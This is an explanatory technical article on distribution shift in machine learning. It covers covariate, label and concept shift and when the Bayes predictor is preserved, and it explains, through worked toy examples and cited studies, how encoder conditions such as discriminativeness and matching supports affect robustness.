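# Invariant representations and robustness to distribution shift: when the Bayes predictor is preserved

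## Background: training on one distribution and predicting on another

Supervised machine learning fits a predictor to labelled examples. The usual reason for trusting it on new examples is that they come from the same distribution as the training examples. In practice the distribution often changes, which researchers call a distribution shift. For example, a hospital may buy a different scanner, or someone may give a pencil drawing to a classifier trained on photographs.

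The shift from photographs to drawings is a standard test case. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, a dataset of pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. The baseline in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) is a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained in the ordinary way on the PACS photographs alone. It averages 33.65% accuracy on the other three styles. Guessing among seven classes would give about 14%, so some of what the network learned from photographs transfers, but not much.

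Classifiers can fail on a new distribution partly because photographs contain many cues that happen to go with the right label. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* that sea turtles tend to appear in front of water and tortoises on land. A classifier can therefore do well on photographs by using the background. Colour and texture are similar cues. When Wang and colleagues altered only the colours and textures of test images, leaving the objects and correct labels unchanged, a network's accuracy fell from about 92% to 87.7% in greyscale, 62.8% with negative colours and 43.0% after a random filter.

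### Domains, losses and risks

A domain is a joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. For example, photographs of animals labeled with the animals' names form one domain, and sketches labeled the same way form another. We train a predictor on the source domain, here the photographs, and then use it on the target domain, here the sketches. The support of a distribution is the set of values with positive probability, so the photograph domain has no sketches in its support.

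A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on a single prediction. The 0-1 loss, common in classification, is 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one. When the label is a quantity, such as a patient's blood glucose, the squared difference between prediction and truth is a natural choice. The risk of a predictor $f$ on a domain $d$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_f^d = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim d}\,[\ell(Y, f(X))].$$

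Under 0-1 loss this is the error rate over everything the domain could ever produce. Nobody can compute it exactly, because that would take, in the medical example of Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a look at every possible patient. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand,

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i)),$$

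within some family of candidate functions. This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given a thousand labelled photographs, ERM looks for the network with the smallest average loss on those thousand. If the examples come from several source domains, ordinary ERM pools them and ignores where each one came from.

Some error remains even for a perfect learner, since an input does not always settle its label. A blurred photograph might show a cat in nine cases out of ten and a small dog in the tenth. The predictor with the lowest possible risk on a domain is the Bayes predictor, and that lowest risk is the Bayes risk. Under 0-1 loss the Bayes predictor picks the most probable label for each input, and the Bayes risk is the average probability that this label is wrong:

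$$f^*(x) = \arg\max_k P(Y=k \mid X=x), \qquad R^* = \mathbb{E}_X\big[1 - \max_k P(Y=k\mid X)\big].$$

The best prediction for the blurred photograph is "cat", which is wrong one time in ten. A domain determines its Bayes predictor only on its own support, because a predictor's risk doesn't depend on its predictions for inputs that never occur in that domain.

### A world of four pictures

These quantities are easy to work out in a world that contains just four pictures.

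| Picture | Probability of the label "cat" | Share of the source | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | 0.9 | 60% | 0% |
| Photo of a dog | 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| Sketch of a cat | 0.9 | 0% | 40% |
| Sketch of a dog | 0.1 | 0% | 60% |

Suppose the only labels are "cat" and "dog", and annotators mislabel each picture with probability 0.1, whether it is a photograph or a sketch. The source contains only photographs and the target only sketches, and cats are more common in the source. Under 0-1 loss, the best prediction is "cat" for every cat picture and "dog" for every dog picture. This prediction is wrong with probability 0.1 on any picture, so the Bayes risk is 0.1 on both the source and the target.

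Because the sketches are no harder to classify than the photographs, any error above 0.1 on the sketches must come from the predictor. The cause is seldom this clear in real data, where a classifier may do worse on drawings partly because some of them are hard to recognise.

Suppose someone has unlimited labelled photographs and finds a predictor with the lowest possible source risk. It must answer "cat" for the cat photo and "dog" for the dog photo. It can give either answer for each of the two sketches, so there are four such predictors.

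| Answer for the cat sketch | Answer for the dog sketch | Source risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| dog | dog | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| cat | cat | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| dog | cat | 0.1 | 0.90 |

These are the only ways to label two sketches, so a predictor with the lowest possible source risk can still produce any of these results on the target, from the best to the worst. More photographs would not narrow the list, and neither would testing on held-out photographs, because those also come from the source.

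Dockès and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. Entrants in a 2017 competition with a million-dollar prize predicted from CT scans whether a person would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The people in the dataset were smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. A winning model could be accurate on held-out scans from that dataset and still misclassify another disease as cancer in an ordinary hospital, where some patients have other diseases.

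A real network's architecture and any earlier training favour some ways of extending the predictor beyond the source data over others, which is presumably why the PACS network beat guessing. This help does not come from the source risk. According to *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021), the source generally provides no information about the target if the two have nothing in common and no link between them is known.

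### Reweighting the source

The classical correction for a change in the inputs is importance weighting, which goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. It applies when the probability of each label given the input is the same on both domains. One multiplies the loss on each source example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)},$$

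the probability of that input on the target divided by its probability on the source. The expected weighted loss on the source then equals the target risk. If the target held the same two photographs with the proportions reversed, 40% cats and 60% dogs, each cat photo would count two thirds and each dog photo one and a half times. The method is still a common one, according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), although it can be unstable in finite samples: where $p_s(x)$ is small, a few examples with very large weights dominate the average.

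Reweighting fails when the training data contains only photographs and the target contains only sketches. Both photographs get weight 0 because they never occur in the target, and the sketches would need weights of 0.4/0 and 0.6/0, which are undefined. The weighted training loss is therefore zero for every predictor. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that includes only men. A few women in the dataset could be given more weight, but without any, no choice of weights will make the data resemble the general population.

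### What the developer sees of the target

In domain adaptation, training uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data, such as labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches. In domain generalization, training uses no target data. The developer often has several labelled source domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and wants a predictor that also works on sketches. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, describe the goal of adaptation as low risk on one fixed target and the goal of generalization as low expected risk on a new, random domain. They also note that in the original 2011 formulation of domain generalization, the predictor could use the new domain's unlabelled inputs at test time. Most later work dropped this option, and they think the benchmarks are largely responsible, because a single classifier does well in every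 style in the usual image datasets.

Unlabelled target data help, but they may not be enough to identify a rule that predicts well on the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with points in a square centred on the origin. A point has label 1 if it lies in the upper half and 0 otherwise. The source contains only the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target contains only the other two. On the source, the upper half and the left half contain the same points, so a rule based on either has source risk 0. On the target, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. A developer who knows both input distributions perfectly and every source label still has no reason in the data to prefer one rule to the other.

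Likewise, in the four-picture world, the developer could learn from unlabelled sketches that 60% of them look one way and 40% another, but all four predictors in the table would remain possible. To choose among the predictors, the developer also needs some connection between the sketches and the photographs.

### An encoder from someone else

That connection can come from the way the data are encoded. An encoder maps an input $X$ to a code $Z$, called the representation of the input. For example, an image encoder may turn the hundreds of thousands of pixel values in a picture into a list of about a thousand numbers. A predictor $h$ then takes only the code as input.

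One person often trains the encoder and another fits the predictor. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, call them the representor and the learner. The representor trains an encoder and freezes it. The learner encodes labelled source data and fits a predictor from codes to labels by minimising the source risk. In the paper's experiments, the predictor is a linear classifier. Target inputs then go through the same encoder and predictor.

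Many developers now also use large image encoders this way. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on an encoder of that name, reports the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's codes for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier is right on 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images and on 71.3% of ImageNet-Sketch, the set of sketch-like images that Wang and colleagues built with the same categories. With two rival encoders, accuracy falls from 89.3% to 71.9% (PEcore) and from 89.1% to 71.8% (SigLIP 2). These figures do not show how much of the loss, about 17 points in each case, a better encoder could recover and how much is due to sketches that are hard to recognise.

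The choice of encoder can greatly affect accuracy on the target distribution, even when the labelled data and the fitting method stay the same. Zhu and colleagues fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the codes of nine frozen encoders, using the photographs, paintings and cartoons of PACS as sources and the sketches as target. Accuracy on the sketches ranged from 79.8% with a small DINOv2 encoder to 96.2% with the largest DINOv3 encoder they tried.

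An encoder can have this effect because two inputs with the same code always get the same prediction. If a photograph and a sketch share a code, whatever the learner finds out from the photograph also holds for the sketch, even if the learner has never seen a sketch. An encoder can also have the opposite effect if its code discards the detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog, because no predictor can recover that detail from the code.

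The representor does not control which predictor the learner chooses. As the four pictures show, several predictors can tie for the lowest source risk and differ widely on the target, so a guarantee for the encoder has to cover all of them. Ruan and colleagues found the condition for such a guarantee when the shift leaves the best possible predictor unchanged. The condition is that the codes keep the information the task needs and take the same set of values on the source and the target. Every predictor with the lowest possible source risk is then also optimal on the target.

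## Shifts that leave the best predictor unchanged

The most familiar shift that leaves the best predictor unchanged is covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes, while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. Let $p_d(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ on domain $d$, and $p_d(y \mid x)$ the probability of label $y$ when the input is $x$. Under covariate shift, a single conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$ holds everywhere:

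$$p_d(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every domain } d \text{ and every } x \text{ with } p_d(x) > 0.$$

If a blurred photograph shows a cat 90% of the time in the source domain, it must also show a cat 90% of the time in any other domain where it occurs.

A classifier that only has to name the most probable label needs less than this. Ruan and colleagues therefore work with a weaker condition, generalized covariate shift. They start from one Bayes predictor $f^*$ for all domains together, the unique predictor with the lowest risk averaged over domains. On every domain, each predictor with the lowest possible risk there must agree with $f^*$ on that domain's support:

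$$f \in \arg\min_g R_g^d \;\Longrightarrow\; f(x) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \operatorname{supp}(p_d).$$

The condition says nothing about inputs outside the domain's support. It does exclude ties. If a picture were equally likely to be a cat or a dog, both answers would be optimal under 0-1 loss, and they cannot both equal $f^*(x)$. (The guarantee also has a separate premise, that the same set of best predictions occurs on every domain.)

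### What the condition requires for three losses

A predictor can give a different output for each input, so it minimises risk by minimising the expected loss at each input separately. The loss determines which feature of $p_d(y \mid x)$ the best output depends on, and only that feature has to stay the same across domains.

With log-loss, the prediction is a distribution $q$ over labels, and the loss is $-\log q(y)$ for the label that occurs. If the true distribution at this input is $p$, the expected loss is

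$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy of $p$, does not depend on the prediction, and the KL divergence is zero only if $q = p$. The best prediction is therefore the whole conditional distribution, and the generalized condition is the same as ordinary covariate shift.

With 0-1 loss, the expected loss of answering $k$ is $1 - p(k)$, so only the most likely label has to stay the same. With squared error, the expected loss of predicting the number $\gamma$ is

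$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\gamma)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}[Y]-\gamma)^2,$$

and only the conditional mean matters. Suppose patients with the same test results have the same average blood glucose in two hospitals, but their values vary twice as much in the second. The best prediction under squared error is unchanged, while the best prediction under log-loss is different.

Suppose careful annotators label the source data and hurried ones label the target data. The same photo of a cat gets the label "cat" with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.6 in the target, so the covariate shift assumption fails. Whether the best prediction also changes depends on the loss.

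| Loss | Best prediction on the source | Best prediction on the target | Extra target loss from keeping the source prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss | cat | cat | 0 |
| Squared error (cat = 1, dog = 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Log-loss | 90% cat, 10% dog | 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.31 |

With two labels coded as 0 and 1, the mean determines the whole distribution, so the best predictor is preserved under the same condition for squared error as for log-loss. Developers often train classifiers with log-loss and then report accuracy. In this example, the source-trained predictor would be overconfident on the target but still give the best label.

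The error rate of that best label rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so accuracy can change even when the Bayes predictor doesn't. The size of the change in $p(y \mid x)$ is also a poor guide to whether the predictor changes. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the best label, while the larger fall from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves it unchanged.

### Label shift, concept shift and conditional shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$. Researchers often name a shift after the factor that changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, uses the standard definitions, in which label shift changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x \mid y)$, and concept shift (or concept drift) changes $p(y \mid x)$ but not $p(x)$.

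A disease becoming rarer is an example of label shift. Suppose that, at any prevalence, 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people have a certain symptom. If half the population is sick, Bayes' rule gives a person with the symptom an 80% chance of being sick. The chance is about 63% at a prevalence of 30%, and about 31% at 10%. Under 0-1 loss, the rule "sick if the symptom is present" therefore remains the best as the disease becomes rarer, until prevalence falls below 20% and the best prediction is "healthy" for everyone. Under log-loss, the best prediction changes with any change in prevalence. Label shift leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged only if no input can occur with two different labels.

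Experimenters can produce concept shift on purpose. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) keeps the images the same and, with probability $\alpha$, replaces each label according to a fixed permutation of the classes. If the permutation swaps "cat" and "dog", a photo labelled "cat" 90% of the time before the change is labelled "cat" with probability $0.9(1-\alpha) + 0.1\alpha$ afterward. Setting $\alpha = 0.375$ gives 0.6, as with the hurried annotators. The best label stays the same as long as $\alpha$ is below one half. The same paper produces covariate shift by blurring, recolouring or restyling images while keeping their labels, and describes $p(y \mid x)$ as only approximately stable. Heavy blur, for example, can make photos of a cat and a dog look the same.

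Authors use "conditional shift" in different ways. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) uses the term for a change in the distribution of outcomes given the observed covariates, which can happen alongside a change in the distribution of the covariates. For example, people of the same age, education and income may answer a survey question differently in two countries because of something the survey did not record. If the majority answer for each profile is the same in both countries, the Bayes predictor under 0-1 loss is unchanged. Other authors use the term for a change in $p(x \mid y)$ with $p(y)$ fixed, such as when a new scanner alters how a disease looks. This kind of shift also may or may not change the best predictor.

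### What the data can show

In the four-picture world, the photographs and the sketches have no input in common. Suppose the annotators of the sketches confused the two words, labelling the cat sketch "dog" with probability 0.9 and the dog sketch "cat" with the same probability. A single Bayes predictor for both domains still exists, and it predicts "cat" for the cat photo and "dog" for the cat sketch. On each domain, every risk minimiser agrees with it on the support, so generalized covariate shift holds, as does ordinary covariate shift. Yet a learner that carried the prediction "cat" over from the cat photo to the cat sketch would be wrong with probability 0.9.

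When the supports are disjoint, the condition therefore rules out only ties, and no set of labelled photographs or sketches could refute it. It is more useful to ask whether inputs with the same code also have the same best prediction. The answer depends on the encoder, which can also make the covariate shift assumption fail even if it held for the raw inputs. If the supports overlap, the condition constrains the shared inputs, but checking it there requires labels from both domains.

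Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a general version of this point. A distribution determines its conditional probabilities only where it puts some probability. If a region never occurs on the source but does occur on the target, one can replace the source's conditional probabilities there with any constant without altering the source distribution. Doing so changes the average of those probabilities over the target, so that average has no definite value. Earlier error bounds measured concept shift by such averages, and Chen and Xia conclude that these bounds are loose and impossible to estimate when the supports differ.

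### How often labels given inputs change

The evidence comes mostly from tabular data, such as census records, where two domains share many of their inputs. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues compared 22 learning methods on five datasets drawn from the US census, traffic accidents and taxi trips. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations on data from one place or year and tested them on data from another.

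To find out why accuracy fell, they used a decomposition that gives most weight to inputs common in both domains. On those inputs, it compares a model's error under source labels with its error under target labels. It attributes the difference to a change in $p(y \mid x)$ and the rest of the drop to a change in the inputs. Their baseline was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to change in $p(y \mid x)$ |
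|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

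The last row is a covariate shift that they built themselves by changing the mix of ages within one state. Among 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight points, the change in $p(y \mid x)$ accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of pairs, and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs in which this change was the main cause.)

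Liu and colleagues suggest that missing variables are the reason. Income depends on local economic conditions that a census form doesn't record, so two people with identical forms can have different expected incomes in California and Puerto Rico. They expect the problem to be rarer in images, because people usually assign labels by looking at the same pixels the model receives.

These figures do not measure how often the Bayes predictor changed. In the example of the hurried annotators, accuracy falls by 30 points, entirely because $p(y \mid x)$ changed, but the best label stays the same. Liu and colleagues define a closer measure, relative regret, as the proportion by which the source-trained model's error on the target exceeds that of the best model for the target. Relative regret is zero in the annotator example. They report small values for five popular benchmarks with shifts between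 demographic groups, such as training on white men and testing on non-white women. Even a large value would not prove that the Bayes predictor had changed, because a model can also do badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) later extended their study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*. The version last revised in August 2025 covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 45 methods. Changes in $p(y \mid x)$ were again the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested a neural network pre-trained for tabular data alongside XGBoost, on nine datasets from two collections of real shifts. Both models were less accurate under concept shift than under covariate shift, but this evidence is weaker because some of the gap may come from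 harder datasets.

Jin and colleagues studied two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Using 680 studies at 65 sites, they tried to predict the estimate at one site from the data at another, adjusting for variables such as age, gender, education and political ideology. Their prediction intervals contained the new estimates less often than intended, which suggests that those variables did not fully explain the differences between sites. Still, when they measured both kinds of shift on a standard scale, the remaining conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. The researchers limit this finding to settings like these, where each laboratory tries to copy the same design. Most of the estimates are differences between group averages, so the results are more relevant to conditional means than to most likely labels.

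Chen and Xia's own measure also works when the supports do not overlap. It uses optimal transport, a way of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, where the cost depends on the distance moved. The cost of moving the source inputs onto the target inputs, plus a small entropy term that makes the solution unique, measures covariate shift. The solution also pairs source inputs with target inputs, mostly nearby ones. The average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs measures concept shift. For a predictor $h$, they prove

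$$R_h^t \le R_h^s + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{Cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{Cpt}},$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the source and the target, $S_{\text{Cov}}$ and $S_{\text{Cpt}}$ are the two shifts, and the constants $L$ limit how fast the predictor and the loss can change.

They applied the bound to a competition on predicting the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, in which thousands of entrants had struggled to generalise to new enzyme families. They used 60 families as the source and each of 120 others as a target. The bound was only slightly above the actual error for most targets, and they attribute the failures to a large concept shift. On PACS, where they measured distances between a network's codes, the bound was much looser, though it rose and fell with the test error within each training run.

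The measure can be positive even when the Bayes predictor is preserved, as the original four pictures show. Suppose photos are closest to sketches of the same animal. The source has 60% cats and the target 40%, so a fifth of the pairs must join a cat photo to a dog sketch. The probability of "cat" differs by 0.8 between these two pictures, so the concept shift is 0.16 even though no picture's label distribution changes. If the distance instead put cat photos nearest to dog sketches, the concept shift would be 0.8. Label noise raises the estimate further, because the estimator compares individual labels. Even with unlimited data, it would return about 0.31 instead of 0.16 under the first distance.

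### When the best predictor moves

If the best answer for the same input differs between domains, no predictor that uses only the input can be optimal on all of them. Zhu and colleagues call this situation posterior drift and give the example of annotators who disagree about which sentences are offensive. Suppose two annotators each label half the data, and one calls a sentence offensive with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.55, so the best single answer is "offensive", with an error rate of 0.45. A predictor that also uses the annotator's identity can give a different answer for each annotator, which lowers the error rate to 0.15.

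Their theorem puts limits on this gain. Let $M$ be the available information about the domain, such as the annotator's age or a description of an image's style. Let $f_{\text{pool}}$ be the best predictor without $M$ and $f_{\text{DI}}$ the best one with it, and let the margin $\gamma$ be the difference between the two highest label probabilities given $X$ and $M$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,\mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{pool}} \ne f_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; P(f_{\text{pool}} \ne f_{\text{DI}}).$$

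In the example, the two predictors disagree on half the data, where the margin is 0.6. The lower limit is 0.3, which equals the gain, and the upper limit is 0.5. If the best label never depends on the domain, the gain is zero, so ignoring the domain loses nothing.

Developers can sometimes restore a common predictor by recording the missing variable. Liu and colleagues also propose collecting target labels for the inputs on which the predictions of source-trained and target-trained models differ most. Between California and Puerto Rico, the predictions differed most for college-educated people in business and educational jobs.

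A third approach needs only unlabelled target data. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that the way labels depend on an image's content can vary between domains but is similar in domains with similar styles. Their method, LADDER, trains separate encoders for content and style, freezes both, and then fits a classifier on the content codes of each source domain. It measures the distance $d_e$ between the distribution of style codes in the unlabelled target images and that in each source domain $e$. To make a prediction, it averages the classifier scores of the $K$ nearest source domains with weights proportional to $\exp(-d_e/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the nearest ones dominate. The style code affects only the weights, which reduces the risk of a classifier using style as a shortcut to the label.

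The method depends on two assumptions that nobody can check without target labels. The first is that domains with similar styles have similar labeling rules, which would fail if two annotators labeled the same kind of text differently. The second is that some source domains are close to the target. In the error bound of Jiang and colleagues, the second assumption appears as a term $(K/E)^{1/m}$, where $E$ is the number of source domains and $m$ is the number of dimensions in which styles vary. With $m = 4$ and $K$ fixed, halving the term takes 16 times as many source domains.

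On FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 kinds of land use, LADDER reached 50.2% accuracy, compared with 46.7% for ERM. A version that gave every source classifier equal weight reached 49.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on the target's style.

The weights mattered much more on iWildCam, which has camera-trap photographs of 182 classes of animals. Jiang and colleagues trained on 64 camera locations and computed separate weights for each new one. Accuracy was 42.3% with ERM, 44.4% with equal weights and 61.7% with LADDER. The best rival method, ARM-CML, which also uses unlabelled images from each location, reached 54.1%. But ARM-CML had the highest macro F1, a score that counts rare and common species equally, with 14.7 against 11.6 for LADDER and 11.2 for ERM. Camera locations differ in which species are common, and, as with the rarer disease, this difference alone can change the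 best predictor. LADDER's gain in accuracy may therefore come largely from favouring the species that are common at similar locations.

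## Two conditions on a representation, and why neither is enough alone

When a shift preserves the Bayes predictor, the encoder determines whether training on the source is guaranteed to find it. Ruan and colleagues put two conditions on the code $Z$. First, it must be discriminative, meaning a single predictor from $Z$ can do as well on all domains at once as the best predictor from the raw input. Second, its support must match across domains, so every code that occurs in one domain also occurs in the others.

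### Keeping what the task needs

Let $R[Y \mid X]$ be the lowest risk, averaged over domains, that a single predictor can reach from the raw input, and let $R[Y \mid Z]$ be the lowest it can reach from the code. Then

$$R[Y \mid Z] = \min_h \mathbb{E}_d\big[R_h^d\big] \;\ge\; \min_f \mathbb{E}_d\big[R_f^d\big] = R[Y \mid X].$$

This is a form of the data processing inequality. Encoding an input cannot make its label easier to predict, because anyone who has the input can compute the code and apply $h$ to it. The code is discriminative when the two sides of the inequality are equal.

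Ruan and colleagues also prove what equality requires. Suppose each input has a single best prediction $f^*(x)$. Then $R[Y \mid Z] = R[Y \mid X]$ exactly when every optimal predictor $h^*$ from the code satisfies

$$h^*(z) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } z \text{ that occur together.}$$

If every optimal $h^*$ makes the same predictions as $f^*$, it has the same risk. For the other direction, suppose some optimal $h^*$ gives a different prediction from $f^*$ for one input $x'$ with code $z'$. Its expected loss at $x'$ is strictly higher than that of $f^*$, because the best prediction there is unique. Its expected loss at every other input is at least as high, so its risk is strictly higher. Since $h^*$ gives one prediction per code, a discriminative encoder cannot give the same code to two inputs with different Bayes predictions.

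The same condition can be stated in terms of groups of inputs. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, puts two inputs in the same group if they have the same best prediction, and calls the resulting partition the Bayes quotient. A code allows optimal prediction exactly when it never gives inputs from different groups the same value. It may split a group, and it is minimal if it records the group and nothing else. In the four-picture world, one group contains the cat photo and the cat sketch, and the other the dog photo and the dog sketch. A code that also records whether the picture is a sketch is still discriminative, but it is not minimal.

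The rule is looser when an input has more than one optimal prediction. Sevetlidis shows that inputs with the same code need only have one optimal prediction in common. For example, if "cat" and "dog" are both optimal for one picture and only "cat" is optimal for another, the two pictures can share a code.

The groups depend on the loss. Two pictures that show a cat with probability 0.55 and 0.95 belong together under 0-1 loss, but not under log-loss. A code can therefore be good enough for choosing labels and too coarse for estimating probabilities. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, gives the exact cost under log-loss for an encoder without randomness:

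$$R_{\log}[Y \mid Z] - R_{\log}[Y \mid X] = I(Y; X \mid Z).$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the input still reveals about the label to someone who already knows the code.

One of the paper's tests uses an input with two variables. The first determines which of two labels is more likely, and the second sets the probability of that label to 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95. A code with only the first variable gave the same accuracy as the full input, 75%, but log-loss rose from 0.504 to 0.562. The formula predicts a rise of 0.0585. A related test used a trained network whose encoder had learned to classify while compressing each input to a single noisy number. The gap was smaller there. A new predictor on the frozen code reached a log-loss of 0.516, compared with 0.499 for a network trained on the full input, and both had an accuracy of about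 75%. Training the encoder further along with the predictor reduced log-loss to 0.500, so the input still held the missing information.

To make a code discriminative, the representor must therefore either know which loss the learner will use or preserve the whole distribution of labels given the input, which is enough for any loss.

### How an encoder can undo covariate shift

Even if the distribution of labels given an input is the same on every domain, the distribution of labels given a code may not be. Johansson and colleagues show why by writing out the distribution on the target. For an encoder $\phi$ and a finite set of inputs, it is

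$$p_t(y \mid z) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} p(y \mid x)\,p_t(x)}{\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} p_t(x)}.$$

This is an average of $p(y \mid x)$ over all inputs with code $z$, weighted by how common each input is in the target distribution. The source formula is the same except that it uses weights $p_s(x)$, so the average can change when the mix of those inputs changes.

Suppose an encoder gives all four pictures the same code. On the source, which is 60% cats, the probability of the label "cat" given that code is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. On the target, which is 40% cats, it is 0.42. The best prediction changes from "cat" to "dog", although each picture's label distribution is the same on both.

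Johansson and colleagues write that the two distributions agree in general only if the encoder is invertible, so that each code comes from a single input. But the distributions also agree whenever all inputs with the same code have the same $p(y \mid x)$, since an average of equal numbers does not depend on the weights. This exception matters because an invertible encoder keeps photographs separate from sketches, so it does not help the supports match. A useful encoder has to merge inputs, but only those with the same best prediction.

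### Four encoders for the four pictures

The four-picture world is small enough to compare encoders directly:

- The identity encoder gives each picture its own code.
- The constant encoder gives all four pictures the same code.
- The crossed encoder gives one code to the cat photo and the dog sketch, and another to the dog photo and the cat sketch.
- The object encoder records only whether the picture shows a cat or a dog.

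The third column of the table is $R[Y \mid Z]$ under 0-1 loss, with equal weight on the source and the target. It is 0.1 for a discriminative code. The last column is the highest target risk among predictors with the lowest possible source risk.

| Encoder | Supports match | Lowest average risk of one predictor | Lowest source risk | Worst target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | no | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
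| Constant | yes | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Crossed | yes | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Object | yes | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The identity encoder is discriminative, but the sketches' codes never occur in the source, so the same four predictors tie as with the raw pictures. With the constant encoder, the learner always answers "cat" because cats are more common in the source, and it is wrong on 58% of the target.

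The crossed encoder's failure is harder to detect. The learner sees only photographs, so it correctly matches one code to "cat" and the other to "dog". On the target, the encoder gives the dog sketch the "cat" code and the cat sketch the "dog" code, so both answers are wrong with probability 0.9. The encoder is good enough for each domain separately, since a learner with labelled sketches could also reach a risk of 0.1. But no single predictor does better than chance on the two domains together, which is why the definition of a discriminative code requires one predictor for all domains.

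No amount of labelled photographs would distinguish the crossed encoder from the object encoder, because the lowest source risk is 0.1 with both.

### Domains that align perfectly and still fail

Many methods for domain adaptation train an encoder to achieve a low source risk and the same distribution of codes on the source and the target. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that a method can meet both goals perfectly and still be wrong about every target input. The paper first notes that a constant encoder gives any two domains the same distribution of codes. Such an encoder usually has a high source risk, so the paper then constructs an example in which the source risk is zero.

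Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and have label 1 if they are above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and have label 1 if they are below 3/2. A single rule, "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2", is right about every input on both domains. The encoder then shifts both intervals onto the interval from 0 to 1:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \le 0 \\ x-1 & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

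The codes now have exactly the same distribution on the two domains. On the source, codes above 1/2 have label 1. On the target, codes below 1/2 do. Whatever a predictor answers for a code, it is right on one domain and wrong on the other, so every predictor satisfies

$$R_h^s + R_h^t = 1.$$

A predictor with source risk 0 has target risk 1, and one with source risk 0.2 has target risk 0.8, so training that lowers the source risk raises the target risk.

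A different encoder, $|x - 1/2|$, would have worked. It also gives both domains the same distribution, this time between 1/2 and 3/2. Codes below 1 have label 1 on both the source and the target, so a predictor with source risk 0 also has target risk 0. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are not enough to tell which encoder is better, because both encoders make the distributions equal and allow perfect prediction on the source.

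The square from Johansson and colleagues, in which the upper half and the left half contain the same source points, gives another example if the encoder keeps only one coordinate. Each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1 in both domains, so the codes have the same distribution in both domains whichever coordinate the encoder keeps.

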